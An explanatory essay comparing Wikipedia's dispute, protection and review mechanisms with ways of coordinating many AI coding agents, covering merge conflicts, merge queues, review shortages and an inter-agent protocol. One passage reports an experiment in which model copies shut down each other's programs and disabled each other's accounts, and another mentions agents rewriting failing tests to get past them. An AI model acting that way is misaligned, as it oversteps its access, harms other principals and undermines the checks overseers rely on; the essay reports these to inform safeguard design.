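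To compare the old and new systems, Cursor had each rebuild the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual. With the model Grok 4.5, the old system had accumulated more than 70,000 merge conflicts when Cursor stopped it after just under two hours. A single file accounted for 7,771 of them, and 1,173 agents had worked on it. The new system had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours, and its most disputed file had 47.

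Most of the new system's roughly 70-fold improvement in these figures came from making far fewer changes, since it worked at about a seventieth of the old pace. If it kept up that pace for all four hours, it had at most one conflict for every two commits, compared with roughly one per commit before. The slower pace may not be a drawback, because Lin suspects that much of the old system's activity was agents redoing one another's work. The new system's code also passed 80% of the tests after four hours, and later all of them. But Cursor changed many things about the system at once, so the comparison can't show which of them mattered.

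Geng and Neubig (2026), in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, compared a planner and its workers with a single agent using the same model. Their planner, which they call a manager, draws a graph of which parts of the project depend on which others. It hands out a part only when everything that part depends on is finished:

$$\text{Ready}_t(v) \iff u \in C_t \ \text{ for every } u \text{ that } v \text{ depends on},$$

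where $C_t$ is the set of parts already merged into the main version by round $t$. Each worker has its own worktree, tests its own code and fixes any merge conflict that it causes.

The team beat the single agent with all three models, both at reproducing research papers and at writing Python libraries. The paper's headline gains of 25.6 and 14.7 percentage points come from one model, MiniMax 2.5, which was very weak at reproducing papers on its own. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest of the three, gained about six points on each kind of task.

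The team took 15% to 154% longer than one agent, even though the method is meant to let agents work in parallel, and it cost 1.7 to 4.3 times as much. The team was also allowed more total steps, although doubling the single agent's step limit barely helped.

In ParallACT, parallel agents mostly did worse than one agent. The tasks were small enough for one agent to manage, and they required two agents to change closely related code. Geng and Neubig's tasks were long, and their manager gave files that depended heavily on each other to the same worker. Dividing work seems to help when there is too much for one agent and the pieces are fairly separate.

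Anthropic's agents wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state. They succeeded on a platform that recorded how each statement depended on smaller ones and kept each statement in its own file, so many agents could work without editing the same files.

In November, Martin reported that 1,000 agents had reproduced the proof without that platform, in 28.7 hours instead of 11 days. They had ordinary tools and the shared database, and their only instruction about organisation was that a lead would divide the work among 999 helpers. The shorter time doesn't measure how well they coordinated, because they also had a newer model, a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 results from the first attempt. Proofs are also unusually easy to divide, because an agent can rely on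 a statement before another agent has proved it, and Lean checks that the proof fits when it arrives. Most software has no such check between its parts.

Naming a leader doesn't achieve much by itself. When Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a fantasy game, telling some groups to take their assignments from a "CEO" agent made little difference. Agents running older models opened pull requests that conflicted, and they abandoned many of them. Agents running Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview avoided conflict by hardly touching one another's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still got most of their changes merged, though the games were bad in every case.

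### How much waiting costs

A project can avoid every overlap by letting only one agent work at a time, so it has to decide how much delay to accept. Subramanian and colleagues estimated this tradeoff with a simulation in MergeGym, their set of tests for coordinating pull requests. They replayed 19,397 pull requests from the histories of 97 repositories under different rules for starting or delaying each one. They counted an overlap when two pull requests were open at the same time and changed the same file.

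| Rule | Overlaps avoided (median) | Extra time to finish all the work (median) |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time, in order of arrival | 100% | 167.3% |
| Delay a change if a model predicts an overlap | 91.7% | 65.0% |
| Delay a change only if an overlap will happen | 100% | 33.4% |

Work that originally took 100 days would take about 267 days with one change at a time and 165 with the predictions. The rule that requires perfect knowledge of the future is only a benchmark, but it suggests that better predictions could cut the delay by up to half.

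The model has plenty of room for improvement. Given one pair that would overlap and one that wouldn't, it identified the overlapping pair about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It avoided so many overlaps partly by delaying a lot of harmless work. Taking turns is wasteful because it also delays harmless work. Only 7.4% of pairs of pull requests that were open at the same time had any file in common, and in a third of those pairs the shared files were only things like documentation and settings.

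The simulation assumes that agents would have done the same work if they had started later. It also counts shared files rather than damage, and many overlaps merge without trouble. Nearly half of the merge conflicts that the same researchers found were between pull requests with no changed file in common, so a rule that avoided every overlap could have left many of those conflicts in place.

Agents may lose less by redoing some work than by waiting. Cursor deliberately lets its agents collide now and then. When it required every commit to be free of errors, one small mistake could halt the whole system while many agents rushed to fix it and interfered with each other's changes. It now tolerates a low, steady rate of errors, and Lin suggests having an agent clean up a separate copy before each release. This is sensible for an experimental browser, but a bank would probably rather have its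 agents wait.

### Where a planner isn't enough

Planning works best when all the agents have the same principal. The planner can move a task from one agent to another without asking anyone's permission, and the developer can overrule a poor choice. The remaining clashes waste time and tokens, but nobody has to win an argument to resolve them. The work still has to be divisible into separate tasks, and Carlini needed a new test to divide it that way.

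A single principal can still miss conflicts between agents that are editing different files. Subramanian and colleagues found 6,945 pairs of pull requests with nearly identical titles, which suggests that two agents may have been doing the same job. In 79.6% of those pairs, the two pull requests changed no file in common, so file locks would have let both go ahead. Similarly, Cursor's old system ended up with three separate packages for handling SQL, the database language.

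Changes in different places can also interfere with each other, as when one agent stores copies of prices and another updates the originals. Carlini's agents found pairs of Linux files that worked separately but failed together. A very good planner might foresee some of these conflicts, but the rest will show up only when somebody tests the combined code, after the agents have written it.

Dividing work is harder when agents have different principals, because a planner has no authority over someone else's agents. Anthropic tested such a case by telling three copies of a model to rewrite the same Python program, each in a different language. The copies didn't know about each other at first. They soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began shutting down each other's programs and disabling each other's accounts. Agents running Mythos 5 nearly always reached a truce eventually,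 but in most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the conflict ended by force or didn't end.

Locks, claims and a planner would all have failed to remove the cause of the conflict, which was that the principals wanted the program in different languages. With a lock, one agent would have finished its Rust version and released the file, and the next would have started replacing it with TypeScript. With claims, all three agents would have tried to claim the whole program, and only one would have succeeded. A planner would have spotted the contradiction immediately, but it could only have asked the principals which language they wanted. The agents also had enough control over the machine to lock one another out, so they could have broken any lock kept on it.

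Principals who are willing to cooperate can agree on a planner. Paliskara and colleagues found that when agents working for different people shared a budget, a designated leader and clearly stated priorities improved the results. The right remedy depended on the setting. When agents had to place a group order, preventing them from ordering until they had read their messages rescued more failed orders than rerunning the task did.

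An open-source project can't count on that much goodwill, but its maintainers control the main version. They could keep a public list where contributors claim tasks for their agents. Claims would have to expire, and each principal could hold only a few, since otherwise someone could reserve half the project and then do none of the work. Anyone could still work on a claimed task in their own copy of the repository, but they would know that the maintainers had promised to look at the claimant's version first. That promise would make a claim a little stronger than Wikipedia's "in use" notice.

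## Page protection and review before changes go live

A claim or an "in use" notice only stops people who choose to respect it. Wikipedia's administrators can also protect a page, which makes the software reject some people's edits. Some language editions also hold back newcomers' edits to every article until somebody has read them. Code repositories have close counterparts to both measures.

### Who can edit a protected page

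Any editor can ask for protection, but only an administrator can apply it. Under Wikipedia's protection policy, administrators should choose the mildest level that will stop the trouble and keep it in place for as short a time as possible. The main levels are:

| Level | Who can edit |
|---|---|
| Pending changes | Anyone, but most readers don't see edits by new or unregistered users until a reviewer accepts them |
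| Semi-protection | Accounts at least four days old with at least ten edits |
| Extended confirmed protection | Accounts at least 30 days old with about 500 edits |
| Template protection | Administrators and editors with a special permission |
| Full protection | Administrators only |

Administrators normally protect a page only after trouble starts, though the main page is always locked. In *Protection from Evil and Good*, Ruprechter, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) counted 196,240 temporary protections of English articles between January 2012 and March 2023. The most common length was a week. Administrators protected about two-thirds of the pages only once, but they protected the article on the basketball player DeMarcus Cousins 30 times. Fewer than 1% of pages are protected at any one time, yet protected articles received about 15% of all views in 2022.

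In genuine content disputes, Wikipedia's protection policy forbids using pending changes, or using semi-protection to favour registered users, because either would put newcomers at a disadvantage. These milder levels also wouldn't stop experienced editors from fighting one another. That leaves full protection, which freezes whichever version is on the page at the time.

When an administrator locks a page during an edit war, editors whose text is missing complain that the wrong version was frozen. In a two-sided edit war, someone can always make this complaint. Wikipedia's official position is that protection doesn't endorse the current version, but readers see that version until the lock ends. Editors who expect a lock therefore have a reason to revert once more before it starts. The policy has a better rule for article titles. If an administrator locks a title while editors are discussing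 whether to change it, the article should keep the title it had when the discussion began, so editors gain nothing by changing it during the discussion.

### What protection did to articles and their editors

Ruprechter and colleagues found that editing surged before a request for protection and fell right after it, whether or not an administrator granted it. Much of the calm after a page is protected would therefore have come anyway. This fits DeDeo's earlier finding that protection can explain at most about 11% of the long-term switches between conflict and calm.

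Ruprechter and colleagues estimated the effect of protection by comparing articles whose protection requests administrators had approved with articles whose requests they had declined. The researchers matched 24,154 pairs by topic, length, quality and recent edits and reverts, then followed each pair for 13 weeks. A program scored the articles' quality from features such as length, headings and references, but it couldn't check whether the text was true.

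The average effect was tiny. A week's protection lowered quality by 0.017 standard deviations in the first week and had raised it by 0.016 by week 12. In the lowest-scoring quarter of articles, it lowered quality by 0.043 standard deviations at first, and the articles later recovered. In the highest-scoring quarter, protected articles were 0.058 standard deviations ahead by week 12, although the difference was not statistically significant. Without protection, good articles tended to get worse and poor ones to improve, presumably because a stranger's edit is more likely to help a short, unfinished article than a polished one.

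Administrators may have had reasons for their decisions that the matching didn't account for. The study also didn't measure whether the edit wars resumed, so it provides more evidence about the side effects of protection than about its main purpose.

Protection might also drive editors away. *Peer-Produced Moderation* (Ajmani, Vincent and Chancellor, 2023) examined 108 protected articles about internet culture and found that 75–85% of the people who had edited them before protection didn't return afterwards. Most of these editors would probably have left anyway, though, because DeDeo's data showed that turnover on busy pages is always high.

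The full study, *Peer Produced Friction* (2023), compared protected articles with unprotected ones that had similar topics, activity and visibility, counting editors over 7, 14 and 30 days. According to a summary from the researchers' group, GroupLens (2023), the effects were large but unpredictable, with some protected articles gaining editors and others losing them. Administrators therefore have little basis for predicting how protection will affect participation on a particular page.

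### Holding edits back until somebody has read them

In January 2009, vandals changed the articles on US senators Robert Byrd and Edward Kennedy to say they had died. Jimmy Wales then urged English Wikipedia to check edits about living people before readers saw them. This eventually led to pending changes, which administrators apply to selected pages.

A newcomer can still edit such a page, and anyone who is logged in sees the edit immediately. Everyone else sees the last accepted version until a reviewer approves the new one, usually within several hours. An edit awaiting review can also delay later edits. If an experienced editor who isn't a reviewer corrects a date in another paragraph while the newcomer's edit is waiting, the correction has to wait too.

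Flagged Revisions is the software behind this, and some language editions use it much more widely. On German Wikipedia it covers all articles, and editors become trusted automatically once they have made enough edits. Tran, Champion and colleagues (2022), in *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*, studied 17 editions for the 12 months before and the 12 months after each one switched it on. Their model was

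$$Y = \beta_0 + \beta_w(\text{wiki} \times \text{time}) + \beta_1\,\text{on} + \beta_2(\text{on} \times \text{time}) + \varepsilon.$$

Here $Y$ is a monthly outcome, such as the number of edits, measured in that edition's standard deviations, and "on" changes from 0 to 1 when the system starts. $\beta_w$ is each edition's trend before the system starts, $\beta_1$ measures a sudden jump, and $\beta_2$ measures a change in the trend. The table gives the jumps.

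| Outcome | Unregistered editors | First-time registered editors | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverted edits that readers could see | −1.78 | −1.76 | −1.27 |
| All reverted edits | −0.54 | 0.02 | −0.40 |
| Share of edits reverted | −0.08 | 0.10 | −0.33 |
| Number of edits | −0.63 | 0.00 | −0.32 |

The review system clearly kept bad edits out of readers' sight, as expected from software that hides edits until someone approves them. It didn't clearly lead the people subject to review to submit better edits, since the share of their edits that others reverted hardly changed.

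Unregistered editors did contribute less, and the effect is probably real. The p-value in Tran and colleagues' table is 0.003, below their corrected threshold of 0.00625, so the result should survive their correction for running several tests, although they write that it doesn't. The study could reliably detect only sudden changes of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so it may have missed smaller losses in the other groups.

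Waits also varied widely among the 17 editions included in the average. German Wikipedia had nearly 20,000 reviewers, and the median delay for an unregistered person's edit was two hours. Russian Wikipedia had 2,422 reviewers and a median delay of more than 13 days. The same software can therefore be a minor inconvenience or a serious obstacle, depending on how many people are available to review edits. The software was also hard to configure and maintain, and in April 2017 the Wikimedia Foundation stopped accepting requests to install it on more editions.

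### Repairing damage after publication

On most pages, English Wikipedia still publishes edits before they are reviewed and fixes bad ones afterward. ClueBot NG, the successor to the bot that defended the Atatürk article, does much of this repair. It broke down four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks at a time. Geiger and Halfaker (2013) used these outages as natural experiments in *When the Levee Breaks*, comparing how long reverts took with and without the bot.

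While the bot was down, bad edits stayed up almost twice as long before being reverted. Other editors and programs at first reverted a smaller share of the edits made during the outages, but they eventually caught up. Wikipedia's repair system therefore kept working without one of its busiest bots, though readers saw the damage for longer.

A delay in fixing a bad change would do more harm in a repository than in an encyclopedia. A false sentence stays in an article until someone removes it, but agents start new branches from a faulty main version and build on the fault. If a project merged 30,000 changes a day, an hour's delay would put 1,250 more changes on top of the bad one. Checking changes before merging is therefore much better than repairing them afterward, though repair is still necessary because no check catches everything.

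### What rejection does to newcomers

The usual argument against strict checks on Wikipedia is that they drive away newcomers. Tran and colleagues cite earlier researchers who blamed quality control for the decline in Wikipedia's growth, because new editors are especially sensitive to how others treat their well-meant but often poor first efforts. They also cite Hill and Shaw's *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts* (2020) as evidence that even subtle barriers can reduce contributions from both newcomers and established members.

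Flagged Revisions seems to have caused little of this damage. Tran and colleagues followed nearly two million new accounts and internet addresses to see which ones made another edit to an article within 60 days. Before the system existed, about 67% of registered newcomers came back after someone reverted their first edit. Once reviewers could reject such edits before publication, that rate fell by about 2%.

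Rejection was associated with a much larger difference than delay. The model's coefficients imply that nearly 90% of registered newcomers returned if their first edit stood, compared with the 67% above. Some of this gap is due to vandals, who are likely to have their edits rejected and may never have meant to stay. Still, a project that wants to keep newcomers should probably worry more about how it rejects their work than about a short wait for approval.

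### Protected branches

A protected branch on GitHub has conditions on merging, such as required tests and approvals. The project can also name owners for particular files and require an owner's approval for changes to them. Wikipedia's administrators mostly protect pages after trouble starts, but a software project can set these rules on its first day, which is sensible where one bad change can stop the whole program from working.

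Wikipedia's requirements for edit count and account age would be nearly useless against agents. An agent could make ten edits in a minute and 500 in an afternoon, so only the age requirement would slow it down, and its operator could get around that by preparing accounts in advance. Maintainers should decide how strictly to review a change by what the file does, checking payment code more closely than a draft of the user manual. The results on article quality also suggest that protection should depend on the content, since it suited polished articles better than unfinished ones.

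Some settings matter more when agents contribute code. An approval should lapse when the agent adds a commit to the pull request, because otherwise unreviewed code could be merged. The tests and protection rules need human owners, so that an agent can't get past a failing test by rewriting it. If an agent has its own account, its principal shouldn't count as an independent reviewer of its work.

### Two changes in a merge queue

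Required tests on each branch still miss changes that work only separately. Suppose an online shop has a function, `shipping(weight)`, that takes a weight in kilograms. Three agents open pull requests:

- A makes the function take grams and updates every existing call to it.
- B adds a gift box that weighs two kilograms. Its code calls `shipping(2)`, and its test checks that the postage is £8.
- C corrects a spelling mistake on the payment page.

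All three pass their tests alone, and reviewers approve them. They enter the merge queue in that order, and the queue tests the combinations:

```
main + A            passes    A merges
main + A + B        fails     B leaves the queue
main + A + B + C    result discarded because it includes B
main + A + C        passes    C merges
```

With A's change in place, `shipping(2)` returns the postage for two grams, so B's test fails. B's agent changes the call to `shipping(2000)` and rejoins the queue. Without the queue, all three changes would have merged and broken the main version.

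B's agent has to make the repair only because its change was behind A's in the queue. If B had been ahead, A's change would have failed, and A's agent would have had to update the new call. Order also decides which editor wins when two editors obey the three-revert rule, but the loser's text disappears, whereas in the queue both features survive and one agent does extra work.

### Testing changes in batches

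Testing every combination takes a lot of computing, so a busy project may test several changes as one batch. If each change independently has a 5% chance of failing, the chance that a batch of ten passes is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60.$$

Four batches in ten then fail, and the project has to find out why. Suppose it does this by testing each change in a failed batch separately. The average number of test runs per change, for a batch of $n$, is

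$$\frac{1}{n} + 1 - 0.95^n.$$

This gives 0.43 for batches of five, 0.50 for batches of ten and 0.69 for batches of twenty. Batches of five give the lowest figure at this failure rate and can cut testing by more than half, but very large batches lose most of the saving.

The calculation covers only changes that are faulty by themselves, but A and B would each have passed if tested separately. Clashes between changes become more likely as the number of pairs grows, and a batch of ten contains 45 pairs while a batch of fifty contains 1,225. Xia and colleagues found interference in one of 834 runs with pairs of ordinary Django tasks. If every pair had that chance independently, about 5% of batches of ten would contain a clash, compared with 77% of batches of fifty. The true rate for agents' unreviewed work is unknown and could well be higher. If a project speeds up by enlarging its batches,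 these failures will probably increase much faster than the number of changes.

### What the tests miss

The queue caught the mistake in the shop only because B's test checked the amount. If the test had just checked that the page displayed a price, everything would have passed, and the shop would have charged customers the postage for two grams.

Tests also can't show that anybody wanted the gift box, or that the code will be easy to change next year. An agent that misunderstands a request may write a test with the same misunderstanding, and its code will then pass. Someone other than the author has to compare the change with the original request, and there may not be enough people to do it.

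### When review can't keep up

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. By the end of the study period, output per active developer had slightly more than doubled, and the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

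The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so the amount of code to read increased even more.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
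| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The company closed the gap mainly by shifting review to AI. Many people who still reviewed code approved it without writing anything. Late in the period, the company also began approving some changes automatically.

The share of pull requests that reverted earlier work declined slightly, and developers' follow-up fixes did not suggest a sudden drop in quality. This is only partly reassuring, because people can revert only the faults they notice, and they were examining less of the code. During ClueBot NG's outages, the revert rate fell because bad edits stayed in place until someone found them. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects and later maintenance problems. Their data also come from a single company that was unusually keen on AI and did not limit AI spending.

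### Who reviews when agents write most of the code

Some companies now merge code faster than people can read all of it. Anthropic merged 30,000 or more changes each day in September. At ten minutes a change, reading one day's changes would take at least 5,000 hours, or a full working day for at least 625 people. AI systems will have to do most of the reviewing, but it is still an open question which reviews people should do themselves.

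He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes can go through without human review, and keeping track of the code that people no longer read. Human reviewers could then concentrate on changes that would be dangerous or hard to undo. Having a different model review the code from the one that wrote it would probably help, since copies of one model may overlook the same errors, but the study didn't test this.

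People should also read a random sample of the changes that AI reviewers approve. If 1% of those changes had a serious fault, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one faulty change. The human reader would still have to recognise the fault, which takes more than approving the change without comment.

The main drawback of strict checks on Wikipedia is that they discourage newcomers. This is mostly not a problem with agents, which don't quit when a maintainer rejects their first pull request. A project can therefore be stricter with agents than Wikipedia is with people, as long as the checks are automatic. When a person does the checking, each rejected attempt takes some of their time, and the agent can produce another in minutes.

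Waiting for review can still drive away human newcomers, and agents may lengthen the wait. Someone offering a first fix to an open-source project could wait behind hundreds of agents' proposals, with a delay closer to Russian Wikipedia's long one than to German Wikipedia's shorter one. Some of those newcomers would have become reviewers, so losing them would worsen the shortage of reviewers. A project could prevent this by reserving some reviewer time for people's first contributions instead of taking every pull request in order of arrival.

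## Discussion, escalation and arbitration

A reviewer can reject a faulty change, but review doesn't help much when two people have each made a sound change and only one can be kept. Wikipedia's editors are supposed to settle such disagreements by talking, and to involve more people only when talking fails. Who decides depends on whether the disagreement is about content (what an article should say) or conduct (how editors behave).

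### One dispute, step by step

Suppose Ruth changes the opening year of a bridge from 1932 to 1934, and Sam reverts her. Wikipedia usually advises Ruth to explain her change on the talk page, a discussion page attached to the article, instead of restoring it. Editors call this "bold, revert, discuss". It is optional, but the three-revert rule limits how often editors who ignore it can revert each other.

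On the talk page, Sam says that cars first crossed the bridge in 1932, while Ruth has a newspaper report of an official opening in 1934. The discussion has no chair or deadline, and they may well agree within the hour to give both dates. If they don't, and nobody else has joined in, either of them can ask an uninvolved volunteer for a third opinion. They can also go to a noticeboard, where editors experienced in judging sources will comment or a volunteer will moderate the discussion, but none of these people can force an outcome.

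Ruth's next option is a request for comment, which invites any editor to discuss a specific question. A bot advertises it, normally for 30 days. An editor who took no part can then close the discussion by summarizing what people agreed on, if anything. The closer judges the arguments by Wikipedia's policies rather than just counting votes. The two-month argument over Mathbot's index ended at roughly this stage.

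If the closer finds that editors agree on giving both dates, Sam is free to disagree. But if he keeps deleting 1934, his conduct becomes the problem, and Ruth can report him to administrators, who may block him within hours. When someone causes trouble for months, editors can collectively ban that person from a subject or from the whole site. The Arbitration Committee is the last resort, and a dispute over one bridge would almost never reach it.

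| Step | Who decides | About what | Usual time | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talk page | The editors involved | Content | Hours to months | An agreed text |
| Third opinion or noticeboard | Outside volunteers advise | Mostly content | Days to weeks | Advice only |
| Request for comment | Anyone comments, and an uninvolved editor closes | Content or policy | 30 days or more | A consensus that editors are expected to respect |
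| Administrators' noticeboards | Administrators, or editors collectively | Conduct | Hours to weeks | Warnings, blocks and bans |
| Arbitration Committee | Elected arbitrators | Conduct | Weeks to months | Binding sanctions, including loss of administrator powers |

The arbitrators could ban Sam, but they wouldn't rule on when the bridge opened. Nobody on Wikipedia can settle the date permanently, because a later discussion can always reach a different consensus.

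### Discussions that nobody finishes

A request for comment is much less useful if nobody closes it. For *Deliberation and Resolution on Wikipedia*, Im, Zhang and colleagues (2018) collected 7,316 requests from seven years and interviewed ten people who often closed them. They found that many requests that needed a formal close never got one, and that this depended partly on the participants' interest and expertise. They also built a model that predicted which requests would go stale with 75.3% accuracy, and it was nearly as accurate after only a week of discussion.

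Requests don't need closing when the participants have obviously agreed. Closing is harder when an argument is long and evenly divided, because a volunteer has to read all of it and then make a decision that disappoints half the participants. A software project with paid staff can assign this job to a named person and set a deadline.

Wikipedia has also shut down some of its dispute procedures. The Mediation Committee, which Jimmy Wales announced on the same day in December 2003 as the Arbitration Committee, helped people negotiate over content, but only if everyone involved consented. Editors closed it in 2018 after years of little use. In 2014 they had ended requests for comment about individual editors' behaviour, which let people list complaints but couldn't impose a sanction. Third opinions aren't binding either, but they have survived, probably because they take one volunteer a few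 minutes.

### What the arbitrators decide

The Arbitration Committee began with 12 members and had 15 in October 2025. Anyone can request a case, but enough arbitrators must vote to accept it, and at least 48 hours must normally pass before it opens. The parties and other editors then submit evidence, one or more arbitrators draft a decision, and the committee votes on each part.

In *Wikitruth Through Wikiorder*, Hoffman and Mehra (2009) coded more than 250 of these decisions and found that arbitrators generally ignored the content of a dispute and ruled on conduct. The kind of misconduct was a good predictor of the sanction. In their view, the committee did more to remove the most troublesome editors and steer potentially useful ones back to work than to make peace between opponents.

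The link between findings and sanctions is limited evidence of consistency because the same people write both. An arbitrator who already wants a ban can write findings severe enough to justify it. More reassuringly, Piotr Konieczny's 2017 study of the committee found that arbitrators' nationality, experience and level of activity had little effect on their decisions. Lack of time affected them much more than it affects ordinary courts, as might be expected because arbitrators are unpaid.

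None of this shows whether disputes ended after a ruling, and neither does the committee's caseload. The committee decided roughly a hundred cases a year in the mid-2000s and has decided fewer than ten in most recent years. Editors may have become more peaceful, but the committee has also handed much of its work to administrators.

### Standing powers in disputed subjects

The committee did this through a system called contentious topics, known until 2023 as discretionary sanctions. The committee can designate a subject that keeps producing misconduct. Any uninvolved administrator can then act alone against an editor who disrupts that subject, for instance by banning the editor from it or limiting reverts on a page. Someone must first have told the editor that the system applies there. The administrator records the sanction in a public log, and the editor can appeal to other administrators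 or to the committee.

The committee has still had to return to the hardest subjects. It made special rules for the Israeli–Palestinian conflict in 2008 and expanded them in 2009 and 2015. In January 2025 it banned eight more editors from the subject and created a new penalty that limits an editor to making about a third of their edits there. Because the real conflict continued throughout, the repeated cases don't prove that the powers failed, but they suggest that administrators with strong powers can at best contain a dispute whose causes lie outside Wikipedia.

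Maintainers who can suspend an agent on their own authority would need similar safeguards. They should log the reason for each suspension, and the agent's principal should be able to appeal.

### Unlinking dates by script

The committee's cases about automated editing are more directly relevant to agents. The largest was about a minor formatting question, whether dates in articles should be links. Editors had linked dates for years, partly because this let registered readers choose whether to see "4 July" or "July 4". This also filled articles with links to pages about particular days. In 2008, editors changed the style guide to discourage date links, and some people began removing them in bulk with scripts and bots. Others denied that the community had agreed to this and put links back.

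A person can't keep up with a script in such a dispute. A script that changes ten articles a minute changes 600 in an hour, and a person who takes two minutes to check each one needs 20 hours to check them all. By then the new format is normal, and restoring the old one looks disruptive.

The committee had already addressed this tactic in 2008, in a case about mass changes to articles on television episodes. It adopted the principle that editors who make many similar edits, and know that others dispute them, must try to resolve the dispute through discussion. They must not use repetition or volume to present opponents with a fait accompli or exhaust their ability to object. The principle applies to many editors making a few edits each as well as to a few editors making many.

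The committee took from January to June 2009 to decide the date case. Early on, it ordered everyone to stop adding or removing date links in bulk until it had ruled. According to The Signpost's *Arbitration report* (2009), the final decision allowed mass unlinking to resume only after the community had approved a process for it, and required bots to work in a manner approved by the Bot Approvals Group. The committee also sanctioned 21 editors, with penalties ranging from a reprimand to a ban from the site.

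In the dispute over date links, Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee decided who had to agree before anyone changed thousands of pages, but not whether dates should be links. Its temporary order kept either side from winning by editing faster. A repository could adopt the same rule for agents. If a principal's agents are converting 300 files to a new style and somebody with standing in the project objects after the tenth, the other 290 should wait. The clause about many editors making a few edits each is especially useful, because a principal could otherwise divide the job among fifty agents and say that none had done much.

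### The Betacommand cases

BetacommandBot tagged images whose uploaders hadn't properly justified using copyrighted material. Much of this work was correct, but many people resented it. The committee's second case about the bot's operator, Betacommand, took about four weeks in early 2008. According to The Signpost's *Arbitration report* (2008), the arbitrators told him to stay civil, run the bot within policy and be more responsive to good-faith questions.

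Part of the problem lay outside his control. A draft of the decision, preserved on a mirror site as Knowledge (XXG)'s *Requests for arbitration/Betacommand 2/Proposed decision*, describes a gap between the written policy on images and what editors did. People had long lived with this disagreement by quietly making exceptions, but it became urgent when a bot applied the policy literally to every image.

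Telling Betacommand to behave better didn't work for long. By July 2009 he had been banned, and the committee then lifted the ban on strict conditions, as seresin reported in *The Report on Lengthy Litigation* (2009). Editors imposed further restrictions, and a third case followed. In January 2012, when that case was in its tenth week, The Signpost's *Four open cases, proposed decision in Betacommand 3* (2012) reported that the arbitrators' proposals ranged from a one-year ban to a clean start, and that none had a majority.

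The case closed about five weeks later. Lord Roem and Zhang (2012) report in *Betacommand 3 closed, proposed decision in Civility enforcement, AUSC candidates announced* that the committee found he had ignored the community's restrictions several times and still wasn't communicating properly with other editors. It voted 10 to 6 to ban him from the site for at least a year. To return, he would have to say what he planned to edit and show that he understood what had gone wrong.

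The third ruling came nearly four years after the second. During that time, the main safeguard was Betacommand's willingness to comply, and Wikipedia's software did not enforce the restrictions he ignored.

### Judging the edits, whoever makes them

Under Wikipedia's bot policy, people accused of running an unapproved bot can't defend disruptive edits by saying they made them themselves. If fast or large-scale edits go against consensus, or contain errors that an attentive person wouldn't make, it is irrelevant whether a bot, a person with a script or an unaided person made them. "No matter the method, the disruptive editing must stop", or the editor may be blocked. Editing fast isn't an offence in itself, particularly if it is brief.

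The case of Rich Farmbrough, an administrator who made enormous numbers of small formatting changes, shows why the committee needs a rule like this. The Signpost quotes an observer who said that only a small fraction of Farmbrough's edits were wrong, but he made so many that the errors took up a great deal of article maintainers' time. If 1% of 10,000 edits are bad, somebody has to find 100 mistakes among 9,900 harmless changes.

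In May 2012 the arbitrator drafting the decision proposed to ban Farmbrough from the site for up to a year. Farmbrough had used automation without disclosing it, so the arbitrator argued that "we have no effective means of enforcing" a narrower penalty (The Signpost, *Arbitration report*, 2012). The committee instead removed Farmbrough's administrator powers and barred him from using any automation. To make the bar enforceable, it treated any edit that reasonably appeared automated as automated.

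Maintainers who can't tell an agent's changes from its principal's have the same difficulty. Under a rule about effects, they can reject 40 careless pull requests in a day without first proving that a program wrote them. The presumption applied to Farmbrough is harsher and will sometimes catch an innocent person who works quickly, so it's better kept for someone who has already broken a restriction.

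### A protocol for agents with different principals

Unlike Wikipedia's editors, two agents with different principals often have nowhere to take a dispute. *MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026) proposes a protocol for this situation, a fixed set of messages that agents from different makers could all use. Every agent connects to a coordinator, a program that keeps the official order of events.

An agent first announces what it intends to do, which files or tasks this affects and how long the announcement stays in effect. If two announcements overlap, the coordinator sends both agents a conflict report that gives the type of conflict, its severity and the parties. Each agent can acknowledge the report, accept it or dispute it. A dispute they can't settle goes to an arbiter chosen under rules set for the session, and an agent can't appoint itself. If nobody rules within a time limit, the coordinator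 blocks further changes to the disputed files.

The coordinator also checks that whoever resolves a conflict is entitled to do so. Before a conflict goes to the arbiter, only an owner of the disputed work or an arbiter can resolve it. Each ruling names the principal who made it, so that everyone can check this later. For work between organisations, the designers recommend a stricter mode in which an agent needs the coordinator's permission before it changes anything.

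In one demonstration, a security engineer's agent set out to fix a bug in how a website checks expired logins, while a code-quality engineer's agent set out to remove duplicated code from two of the same files. The coordinator reported the overlap, and both agents, asked separately, said the security fix should go first. The second agent then tried to save changes based on the old versions of the files. The coordinator rejected them, and the agent redid its work on the new versions.

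This is a sensible way to handle the overlap, but the dispute was easy. Both changes could go in, so only their order was in question, and both agents used the same company's models. In another demonstration, two agents kept disagreeing until an arbiter ended the dispute, but the arbiter was Claude, instructed to act as a judge. Qian and colleagues didn't measure whether its rulings were good or whether real principals would have accepted them.

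Qian and colleagues ran one performance test, in which three agents reviewed related code. The review took 131.8 seconds when the agents worked in turn with human-style mediation, and 27.4 seconds under the protocol. The researchers ran each version once, and they acknowledge that a single run shows only that a large time saving is possible. The agents using the protocol also worked in parallel. In the slower version, the agents' own thinking took 63 seconds, so letting them think in parallel would have saved considerable time under almost any scheme. A fairer test would compare parallel agents with and without the protocol, and would also score the reviews.

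The software's 223 automated tests, 66 of which simulate attempts to get round its rules, provide better evidence that the rules work as written. They don't cover a dishonest coordinator, because the design assumes an honest one. The coordinator finds overlaps by comparing the files and tasks that agents declare, so it would miss a semantic conflict between changes to different files.

### Two principals who want opposite things

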